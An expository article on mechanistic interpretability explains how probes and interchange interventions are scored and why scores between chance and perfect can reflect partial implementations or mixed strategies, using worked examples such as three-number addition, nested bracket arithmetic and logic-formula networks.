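# Partial implementations and mixed strategies in trained neural networks

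## What it means for a network to run an algorithm, and to run it only partly

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula whose constants are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, in terms a person could follow, such as adding two numbers and then adding a third. The procedure they propose is often only partly right. If the network follows it only on some inputs, or only approximately, this is a *partial implementation*. If two or more mechanisms contribute to the network's behaviour, on different inputs or on the same one, this is a *mixed strategy* (unrelated to the game theory term). In both cases, the usual tests give scores between chance and perfect, which are hard to interpret.

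### Same answers, different steps

Suppose a network adds three numbers X, Y and Z and never makes a mistake. It might compute P = X + Y and then add Z, or compute Q = Y + Z and then add X. The two procedures agree on every input, so checking the answers can't show which one the network uses. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), who trained a small language model on this task in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C", which has the same truth table as "(A or C) and (B or C)", so a network trained only on inputs and correct answers could learn either.

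Such algorithms differ in their *intermediate variables*, the quantities they compute between input and output. The first procedure has the intermediate variable P, and the second has no such variable. In this field, a *hypothesis* is a candidate algorithm written as named variables and rules linking them. "X + Y first" becomes the two rules P = X + Y and output = P + Z. The *trivial model* is a hypothesis with the single rule output = X + Y + Z, which leaves the steps unspecified. It is always correct for a network that adds perfectly, but it gives no information about how the network adds.

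### Where the steps would have to be

To test a hypothesis, one has to look inside the network. A network consists of *layers*, stages of arithmetic that run one after another, and the numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the text comes in as a row of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits). Each token has its own list of numbers, the *residual stream*, that runs through the whole network. *Tracr* (2023) describes it as a kind of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), they read from the current and earlier positions and write to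 the current one. So when a transformer of this type reads "X + Y + Z =", it can combine X and Y as soon as it reaches Y, but it does not yet have access to Z. That makes P easier to form early than Q, though it does not prove that any given network forms P.

The network turns the last state of the stream into *logits*, one score for each token that could come next, and then turns the logits into probabilities. For "4 + 5 + 3 =", the logit of "12" should be highest. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the last state of the stream as the sum of the starting list for that token and everything the layers have added to it. Many parts of the network can therefore raise or lower the same logit at once.

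### Probes

One way to look for P is to train a *probe*, or diagnostic classifier, which is a small model that predicts an intermediate variable from the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many triples, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict X + Y from them. If the probe also succeeds on triples it was not trained on, that layer contains information about X + Y.

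A network can hold a value without using it to produce its output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network built by hand. Given inputs X, Y and Z, its three inner units hold X + Y, X + Y + Z, and Z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read X + Y perfectly from the first unit, yet deleting that unit would not change any answer. The researchers found a similar gap in a trained network. They trained the language model BERT to judge how two sentences relate logically, then probed it for the relation between the sentences' object phrases. The probes found this relation at nearly every place they tried, but interventions showed that only a small number of those places affected the answer in the right way.

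### Interchange interventions

Instead of the probe, they used the *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input, the *base*, while replacing some of its activations with those from another input, the *source*. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the researcher first runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at the place where P is supposed to be. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwriting the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and the later layers compute their output from the replaced activations.

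We can apply the same operation to the hypothesis. P comes from the source, so it is 4 + 5 = 9, and Z comes from the base, so it is 3. The predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either the base (6) or the source (15). If the network also produces 12, that is evidence that the place carries X + Y and that the later layers treat it as X + Y. In the hand-built network, overwriting the unit that holds X + Y leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails even though the probe succeeded.

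A single pair of inputs proves little, and this particular pair has a flaw. If the place carried Q = Y + Z instead, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. The two hypotheses coincide here because X and Z both rise by 3 between base and source. With (4, 5, 8) as the source they come apart:

| What the replaced activations carry | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
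| P = X + Y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Q = Y + Z | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The full sum | 15 | 17 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run the test on many pairs and report the share on which the network's output matches the prediction, called the *interchange intervention accuracy* or IIA. IIA is the usual measure of a hypothesis's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the hypothesis matches what the network does inside. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab note that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score imperfectly under intervention, because it solves the task in a different way from the one hypothesized.

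### Choosing the place

To perform the swap, researchers must choose which part of the activations to change, and a hypothesis about the algorithm does not specify this. The claim that a given variable sits in a given part of the activations is called an *alignment*, and a swap may fail only because the alignment was wrong. The part need not be a set of individual units. Networks tend to spread a quantity over many units, so researchers often rotate the list of activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and rotate back. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both pairs alike, or both pairs different). Earlier work had found no set of units in this network that matched the variables of the obvious algorithm, but rotating the activations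 revealed them.

It is hard to decide which transformations to allow when matching a network to an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem showing that, if any transformation is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, under mild conditions on the network. Restricting the search to simple transformations helps but does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing else. An alignment can use a direction halfway between this idle unit and the direction that controls the verb. Because this halfway direction both carries gender information and affects the verb, swapping values along it makes the model appear to choose its verbs by gender. The researchers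 found false matches of this type in existing language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for implementing it.

Suppose a network computes P = X + Y for every input except X = 7 and Y = 8, where it acts as if P were 14. We can always write a second algorithm that includes this exception and fits the network perfectly. By the strict definition, the network runs this second algorithm, not the simple one. Geiger and colleagues accept this, but they suggest that the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation, because simpler algorithms may predict more about new cases and because only the simple one lets us say that the network got 7 + 8 wrong. Saying that a network "partly" runs an algorithm depends on some such preference for simplicity, since without it we would say that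 the network fully runs a more complicated algorithm.

### Four ways to fit imperfectly

A hypothesis may hold *on only some inputs*. For example, a network might compute P first when X is 3 or less and Q first when X is larger. Pîslar and colleagues use a similar example. The inputs on which one hypothesis holds form a *region*. Swaps between two inputs inside the region give the predicted result, but many swaps involving an input from outside it do not, so the average success rate over all swaps falls in between.

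*Several mechanisms may also act on the same input.* One part of the network might compute P and add Z while another recalls the answers to familiar triples, and both add to the logits. When a researcher replaces P as above, the adding part raises the logit of 12, but the recalling part still receives (1, 2, 3) and raises the logit of 6. The network outputs whichever answer ends up with the higher logit. The hypothesis then passes on some pairs and fails on others, even though the network computes and uses P every time.

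The *strategy may change over training*. A network might memorise the sums in its training data early on and compute P only later. Geiger and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that general methods gradually replace memorised solutions. Researchers follow the process through *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different moments of training. A checkpoint from the middle of the change will contain parts of both strategies. Taken alone, it looks like one of the other cases, so researchers need a series of checkpoints to see the change.

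Finally, a network may follow the algorithm *everywhere but only approximately*. It might represent X + Y with a small error, so that a sum of 9 is stored as anything from 8.4 to 9.6. The swap in the example would then usually give 12, but occasionally 11 or 13.

These descriptions can overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines approximate fit in terms of three choices: a measure of distance between the two results, a distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the distances in one number. Its example compares ordinary addition of two numbers with a coarse version that uses only multiples of ten. For 12 + 25, the coarse version adds 10 and 20 to get 30, which matches the true sum, 37, rounded down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25 it also gets 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The coarse version is off by ten whenever the last digits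 add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the coarse version is exactly right 55% of the time. It can be described accurately either as an approximation that is never off by more than ten or as an exact account of the region where nothing carries over.

### Why the score does not settle it

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the common reading of the score, in which a hypothesis fits the network exactly at 100% and approximately below that, to the degree the score indicates. This is a fair definition of a graded scale, but as a description of the network's internals it treats every score below 100% as if the network loosely followed the algorithm everywhere. Any of the other three cases can produce the same score. Pîslar and colleagues warn that an analysis scoring 70% could be mostly successful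 or completely misleading about the network.

Li and colleagues tested whether a place in a middle layer of their logic network already carried the final answer to "(A and B) or C", and the score was about 0.78. A place that carried only C would score about the same, so the common reading of such a score, as a sign of a slightly noisy copy of the answer, can be far off. Whenever "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so if the place carries only C, swaps should go wrong only between an input where "A and B" is true and one where it is false. In their data A, B and C were each true half the time, so three eighths of all pairs are mixed in this way, and half of those should fail, which gives an expected score of about 0.81. Li and colleagues found the pattern by sorting the inputs according to which pairs could be swapped successfully, and this separated the inputs almost exactly by whether "A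 and B" was true.

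## How to read a probe accuracy between chance and perfect

Probe scores can mislead in the same way as the intervention score of 0.78 in the logic network. An early example is in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018). They trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic, then used probes to decide between two procedures the networks might be following. One procedure fitted much better than the other, but the overall score does not show that it fitted badly on a particular kind of expression.

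### Two ways to work through brackets

The expressions consist of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, as in (10 − (5 + 3)), which equals 2. The network reads one symbol at a time and must give the expression's value at the end. An expression with nine numbers is 33 symbols long, so the network must carry information forward as it reads, and which information it needs depends on the procedure it uses.

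The *recursive strategy* works out each bracket separately. It keeps a current result, which starts at 0, and a mode, either add or subtract. When it reads a number, it adds the number to the result or subtracts it, according to the mode. A plus or minus sign sets the mode. At an opening bracket, it saves the result and the mode, then starts again from 0 in add mode. At the matching closing bracket, it retrieves them and adds the bracket's value to the saved result or subtracts it, according to the saved mode. Brackets can be nested, so it keeps the saved values on a stack, a list where the last item in is the first out.

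The *cumulative strategy* keeps one running total for the whole expression, and adds or subtracts each number as it is read. In (8 − (5 − 2)), it has to add the 2, because the 2 reduces an amount that is itself subtracted. To get the signs right, the strategy tracks a mode, either add or subtract, which it flips at every minus sign and keeps at every plus sign. At an opening bracket it stores the current mode without changing it, and at the matching closing bracket it restores that mode. It therefore needs a stack only for modes, not for results.

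So the two strategies need to store different values. When the network has just read the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive strategy stores the value of the innermost bracket, 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative strategy stores 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

### What the probes found

The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, here only 15 numbers long, and updates it after each symbol using learned "gates" that set how much of the old state to keep. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 of these networks on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Most of the networks handled lengths they had not seen in training, though their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer. The researchers then probed the best network.

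For each strategy, the researchers worked out the result a network following it should hold after every symbol, and trained a probe to predict that result from the hidden state. They used linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the 15 numbers in the hidden state, so that the probe would read out a value rather than calculate it. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and prescribed values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted the cumulative strategy's mode with an accuracy between 0.98 and 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 on those with nine.

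The cumulative strategy's total stays constant through signs and brackets, then jumps at the next number, whereas the total that the probe read from the network drifted a little at every symbol. The researchers suggested that a better hypothesis would have the network absorb information more gradually.

The second problem was that the cumulative probes did very well on fully *left-branching* expressions, such as ((8 − 5) − 2), where all the opening brackets come at the start, and badly on fully *right-branching* ones, such as (8 − (5 − 2)), where all the closing brackets come at the end. A network using the cumulative strategy with an unreliable stack should show the opposite pattern. It would have to retrieve stored modes repeatedly in a left-branching expression, but never in a right-branching one, because no number follows a closing bracket there. Yet the GRU's own answers were also much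 worse on right-branching expressions.

Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows a strategy that "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. That phrase covers two kinds of approximation. The smooth drift looks like the result of applying an algorithm inexactly to every input, while the difference between left- and right-branching expressions looks like the result of applying an algorithm to only some inputs.

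### Where the strategies coincide

It helps to run both strategies by hand on the two short expressions. The comparison below is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the two procedures. A third row shows a cruder method that ignores the brackets and applies each sign to the next number. Here are the values after each symbol of ((8 − 5) − 2):

| Symbol read | ( | ( | 8 | − | 5 | ) | − | 2 | ) |
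|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignoring brackets | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

And for (8 − (5 − 2)):

| Symbol read | ( | 8 | − | ( | 5 | − | 2 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cumulative | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
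| Ignoring brackets | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two strategies produce identical values at every step of a left-branching expression of any length. All the opening brackets come before the first number, so the recursive strategy only ever stores a 0 and an add mode, and restoring them changes nothing. The cumulative probes did best on these expressions, but high accuracy here is not evidence that the network uses the cumulative strategy rather than the recursive one, or even that it pays attention to brackets.

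This may also explain why the misfit was in the opposite direction from the one expected. The cumulative strategy needs its stack on left-branching expressions, but a network could ignore the brackets there and apply each sign to the next number, which always gives the right answer. The GRU can hardly ignore brackets everywhere, because the mode probe did well on mixed expressions of up to five numbers. It might still use the shortcut where it works and handle deeper nesting poorly, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

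The contrast between 0.95 and 0.52 is still evidence for the cumulative strategy. There are 1,430 ways to bracket nine numbers, of which one is fully left-branching and one fully right-branching. If all of them were equally common, a sample of 5,000 expressions would contain three or four of each of these two shapes. So the 0.95 comes almost entirely from mixed shapes, where the strategies differ. For the same reason, a complete failure on fully right-branching expressions would barely lower it.

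A score of 0.52 also does not mean that the network is half recursive. Because the recursive and cumulative rows are correlated (0.44 in the second table and 1 in the first), a network that held only the running total would still give the recursive probe a score well above zero.

### Equal averages, different networks

The mode has only two values, so random guessing is right half the time. A mode probe that scores 0.90 might be right on 90% of inputs of every type. Or it might be right on every input in a group that makes up 80% of the test set and guess on the other 20%, since 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The first case suggests that the network always keeps a somewhat noisy record of the mode. In the second, the network has a perfect record on most inputs and no record that the probe can read on the rest.

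Changing the test set also affects the two cases differently. If the difficult group made up half of the inputs instead of a fifth, the uniform score would stay at 0.90 and the split score would fall to 0.75. The split score therefore depends partly on how the researcher sampled the inputs.

Psychologists made the same mistake with children's arithmetic. For about fifteen years, many of them accepted the "min" model, in which first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The model predicts that solution times rise linearly with the smaller number, and average times did so in many studies.

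In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, the psychologist Robert Siegler (1988) describes testing the min model a year earlier in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. He timed children on simple additions and asked them how they had found each answer. The times, averaged over all trials, again fitted the model. But the children described five approaches, most children used at least three, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

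Children's reports might be wrong, so Siegler sorted the solution times by the strategy each child had named. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variation in solution times, a better fit than on the data as a whole. On the other trials, it never explained as much as 40%. The min model had fit the averaged times even though it described only about a third of what the children were doing.

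Counting from one takes as many steps as the sum, which also grows with the smaller number, so a mixture of strategies can produce roughly the line that the min model predicts. The mixture also varied with the problem, so a different set of problems would have given a different average. Kindergarteners and first graders more often counted up from the larger number on 9 + 1, where it saves nine counts out of ten, but more often counted from one on 5 + 5.

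*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilds an early version of Siegler's theory as a small neural network that adds numbers from 1 to 5. The network recalls an answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise counts up step by step. Rahman and Shrager built in the choice between the two methods, so the model is an example of a mixed strategy in a network but isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

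### Scoring each type of input separately

Siegler's remedy also works for probes. A researcher can sort the inputs by a property that doesn't depend on the probe, then score the probe on each group separately. Hupkes and colleagues found the misfit by doing this for length and for branching.

Sometimes the breakdown changes what a score means. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a few objects through up to 100 reshufflings and give their order after each one. One possible method, the *associative algorithm*, combines neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, then fours, then eights, doubling at every layer. After five layers, each position has combined 32 reshufflings, which is enough to determine the order of the objects at the first 32 positions but not at the later ones.

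A probe for the order at that layer would be right on 32% of positions, plus some lucky guesses. If the model follows the associative algorithm, it has the complete answer at the early positions and hasn't yet computed it at the others, though the overall accuracy could be mistaken for a weak trace of the answer. In the trained models, probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Li, Guo and Andreas broke the scores down by sequence length and confirmed that deeper layers had solved exponentially longer sequences.

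The drawback is that someone has to think of the right property to sort by. Branching is an obvious choice for bracketed expressions, but most tasks have no obvious choice. Some newer methods search for the groups automatically.

### Scoring only where the hypotheses disagree

A probe can support one hypothesis over another only at points where they predict different values. For the arithmetic network, the two strategies give the same values throughout any left-branching expression. In (8 − (5 − 2)), they differ at four of the nine symbols: the second opening bracket, the 5, the second minus sign and the 2. The last symbol of an expression is never informative, because both strategies end on the correct answer. The network's output is also a weighted sum of the hidden state, so training pushes the answer into a form that a linear probe can read.

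It is safest to work out the differences between algorithms before looking at the results. Li, Guo and Andreas did this for several algorithms, including a rival to the associative algorithm that they call the *parity-associative algorithm*. Any reshuffling can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the whole sequence, which takes only a few layers, and then computes the rest of the answer by repeated doubling.

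A probe for the order of the objects cannot distinguish these two algorithms, because its accuracy should rise exponentially with depth under both. A probe for parity can, because its accuracy should reach 100% in the early layers under the parity-associative algorithm but not under the associative one. Some trained models showed the first pattern and others the second, even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. In models of the associative type, a linear probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a model using an algorithm must show the matching pattern, but that the pattern does not prove the model uses the algorithm, since other mechanisms could produce it.

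A researcher can also choose a variable that simpler hypotheses cannot account for. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained networks to track how deeply nested a bracket sequence is at each point. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can find it in any network that counts brackets, even one that doesn't represent which brackets are open. For example, "([" and "[(" have the same depth but must close in a different order. In a follow-up experiment, Jiang therefore probed for the list of open brackets, and only at positions where counting doesn't help predict it.

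### Baselines for the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For comparison, they made up a *control task* that gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

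| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the largest is nearly as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered that accuracy and greatly reduced its ability to memorise.

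Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from the words themselves, before any training on how they combine. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

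Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticised control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table, so the control task is not much like the task it stands in for. Selectivity thus measures how well a probe can do by memorising words, and it can miss other shortcuts.

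Control tasks remain the usual baseline for a probe, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Recent studies tend to adapt the control to whatever a probe could exploit in their task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a language model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when the researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. This control also corrects for averaging,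 because it removes the part of the score that comes only from differences between groups of inputs.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks from categories to numbers, so they can be used for a running total. Each short sequence of words gets a random number, and no sequence appears in both the training set and the test set, so memorising the training sequences cannot help on the test set. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a comparison with the best classifier built from surface features of the inputs. For nested arithmetic, the total that ignores brackets would be a natural surface baseline. If a probe does no better than this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that the network handles nesting.

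Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but a statistical test could not distinguish their scores from those on the random copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers of the real BERT did better than the random copies. Méloux and colleagues explain that the words already carry much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers. The useful measure is therefore how much better a probe does on a trained network than on a random one.

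Memorisation is not the main concern in the arithmetic study, because a linear probe on 15 numbers has only 16 adjustable constants. The comparison between strategies also serves as a rough control, since a probe of the same size did much worse on the recursive results. An untrained GRU would be a more informative baseline, because its hidden state also carries traces of the latest symbols. In left-branching expressions, the total depends only on each number and the sign before it, so a probe might predict the total fairly well from those traces.

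### Decodable and used

Even a perfect score that passes all of these checks doesn't show whether the GRU uses its running total, just as a probe could read X + Y from a unit that the hand-built network ignored. Testing whether the GRU uses the total requires an intervention.

A network's final layer can contain the right value even when the network gives the wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the model's final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, or 37 times as often as chance.

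Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for the same gap in networks that solve their task almost perfectly. They trained small transformers on balanced sequences of brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Probes could read both the depth of nesting and the distance between two brackets, counted in steps through the nesting tree. When the researchers deleted the directions that the probes had found, the networks' accuracy hardly changed. When they stopped the closing bracket from attending to its partner, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by about 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They concluded that the networks depend on finding the partner and not on the decodable depth and distance, though other interventions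 suggested that these quantities help guide attention.

Jiang points out that deleting a probe's direction may not remove the information from the network. For example, a network might store a value y twice, as the pair (y, y), and the probe might read only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read y from the second copy. If the network relies on that copy, its accuracy will not change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it never used y.

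This is close to what Jiang found in networks trained on bracket depth and similar tasks. In every case, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance or the maximum number of directions had been deleted. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the representations that had seemed irrelevant after a single deletion turned out to be responsible for most of the models' performance on the task.

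The probe's direction can also be a poor guide to what influences the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that reads whether a statement is true from a language model's activations, and split its direction into many simpler features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones that most influenced the model's behaviour. Selecting features by both their alignment and how active they were changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

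## How to read an intervention score between chance and perfect

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network uses a value. The resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is an average over pairs of inputs, whereas a probe's accuracy is an average over single inputs. A hypothesis that holds on 90% of inputs can therefore have an IIA of only 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

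### Counting pairs

Take a hypothesis with one intermediate variable, and a set of n inputs. For each base b and source s, let N(b, s) be the network's output on b after the swap, and let H(b, s) be the output that the hypothesis predicts. Then

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

The sum runs over all n² pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition, which allows swaps of several variables at once, each from its own source. A thousand inputs make a million pairs, so researchers usually score a random sample.

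The same paper includes a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "A and B", where A and B are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B and h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B, are the pair (A, B) rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

The hypothesis is that the network stores A in one place and B in another, then combines them. Suppose a researcher aligns A with h₁. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the hypothesis predicts "true", since A comes from the source and B from the base. But the network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and outputs "false".

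The paper works through only this pair. Running all 16 by hand shows that the other 15 pass, so the IIA is 0.94, even though h₁ mixes A with B. The score is high because on 12 of the 16 pairs the hypothesis predicts no change in the answer. A unit that the network ignored would pass all 12 and score 0.75. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues called a pair *impactful* if the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the output. Here only four pairs are impactful:

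| Place aligned with A | IIA, all 16 pairs | IIA, the 4 impactful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A unit the network ignores | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| h₁ | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| The rotated direction that holds only A | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chance agreement can therefore be much higher than one divided by the number of possible answers. It depends on how often the intervention should change the answer in the sampled pairs, which the overall IIA alone doesn't show.

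### Learning which part to swap

In the small network, one can rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and rotate forward again. Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it.

The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates, k, to give each variable. DAS starts with some rotation of that layer's activations. For each training pair, it rotates the base's and the source's activations, copies k coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the output predicted by the hypothesis more probable. The network and the hypothesis stay fixed. Choosing k used to require a manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the number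 of coordinates too.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The hypothesis has two variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. Here are the scores for a network with 16 units per layer, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
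| 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The network and the hypothesis are the same in all nine cells. A researcher who looked only at layer 2 would have rejected a hypothesis that fits perfectly in layer 1. Without rotation, the best groups of individual units the researchers found in layer 1 scored only 0.73. The scores in the cells come from the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they are probably somewhat high.

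For comparison, a hypothesis with a single variable, for the first pair only, scored between 0.85 and 0.90 in layer 1. This high score is unsurprising because the hypothesis is a less complete account of the same procedure. The hypothesis that the network only stores the first object's identity scored near 0.50 at every layer.

### When a hypothesis holds in one region

Suppose now that the place is right and the hypothesis is true, but only in a region that contains a share p of the inputs. If the base and the source are independent random draws, both fall in the region with probability p², and all of these swaps succeed. Every other pair includes at least one input from outside. If those pairs match the prediction only by chance, at a rate c, then

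IIA = p² + (1 − p²)c

| Share of inputs in the region (p) | IIA if c = 0 | IIA if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.545 |

With no chance agreement, the score is lower than the fraction of the input space the hypothesis covers. When chance agreement is high, the score can be higher than that fraction, as in the row where p is 0.5. Solving for p gives p = √((IIA − c)/(1 − c)). An IIA of 0.70 would mean the hypothesis covers 84% of the inputs if c is 0, but 63% if c is 0.5.

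The square appears because both inputs have to be in the region, but that requirement doesn't always hold. If a network stores the right value on every input but uses it only on some, only the base input has to be in the region, and the score is p + (1 − p)c. The same formula applies if the researcher only pairs inputs that are both inside the region or both outside it. With p = 0.9 and c = 0, pairing inputs this way raises the score from 0.81 to 0.90 without any change in the network.

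A different pattern arises when the inputs fall into two regions, and swaps succeed within each but fail across them except by chance. If the regions have shares p and 1 − p, then

IIA = p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)c

For two equal halves and c = 0, this gives 0.50. A hypothesis that holds on 80% of inputs and fails on the rest would score 0.64, so the two-region case looks worse even though every input belongs to a region where swaps work. The score drops further with more regions, to 0.1 + 0.9c for ten equal ones.

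The network that evaluates "(A and B) or C" has two such regions, with p = 0.75 and c = 0.5. Swaps within the smaller region succeed trivially, because "A and B" is true for every input there, so the final answer is always "true" and a swap can't change it. None of the pairs inside that region are impactful.

Some published figures look like an IIA but are calculated differently. When Li and colleagues sort inputs by which swaps succeed, they count two inputs as compatible only if the swap works in both directions. If chance successes in the two directions are independent, c² replaces c in the formulas. For p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the figure would be 0.44 instead of 0.625.

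### Regions, noise and wrong hypotheses

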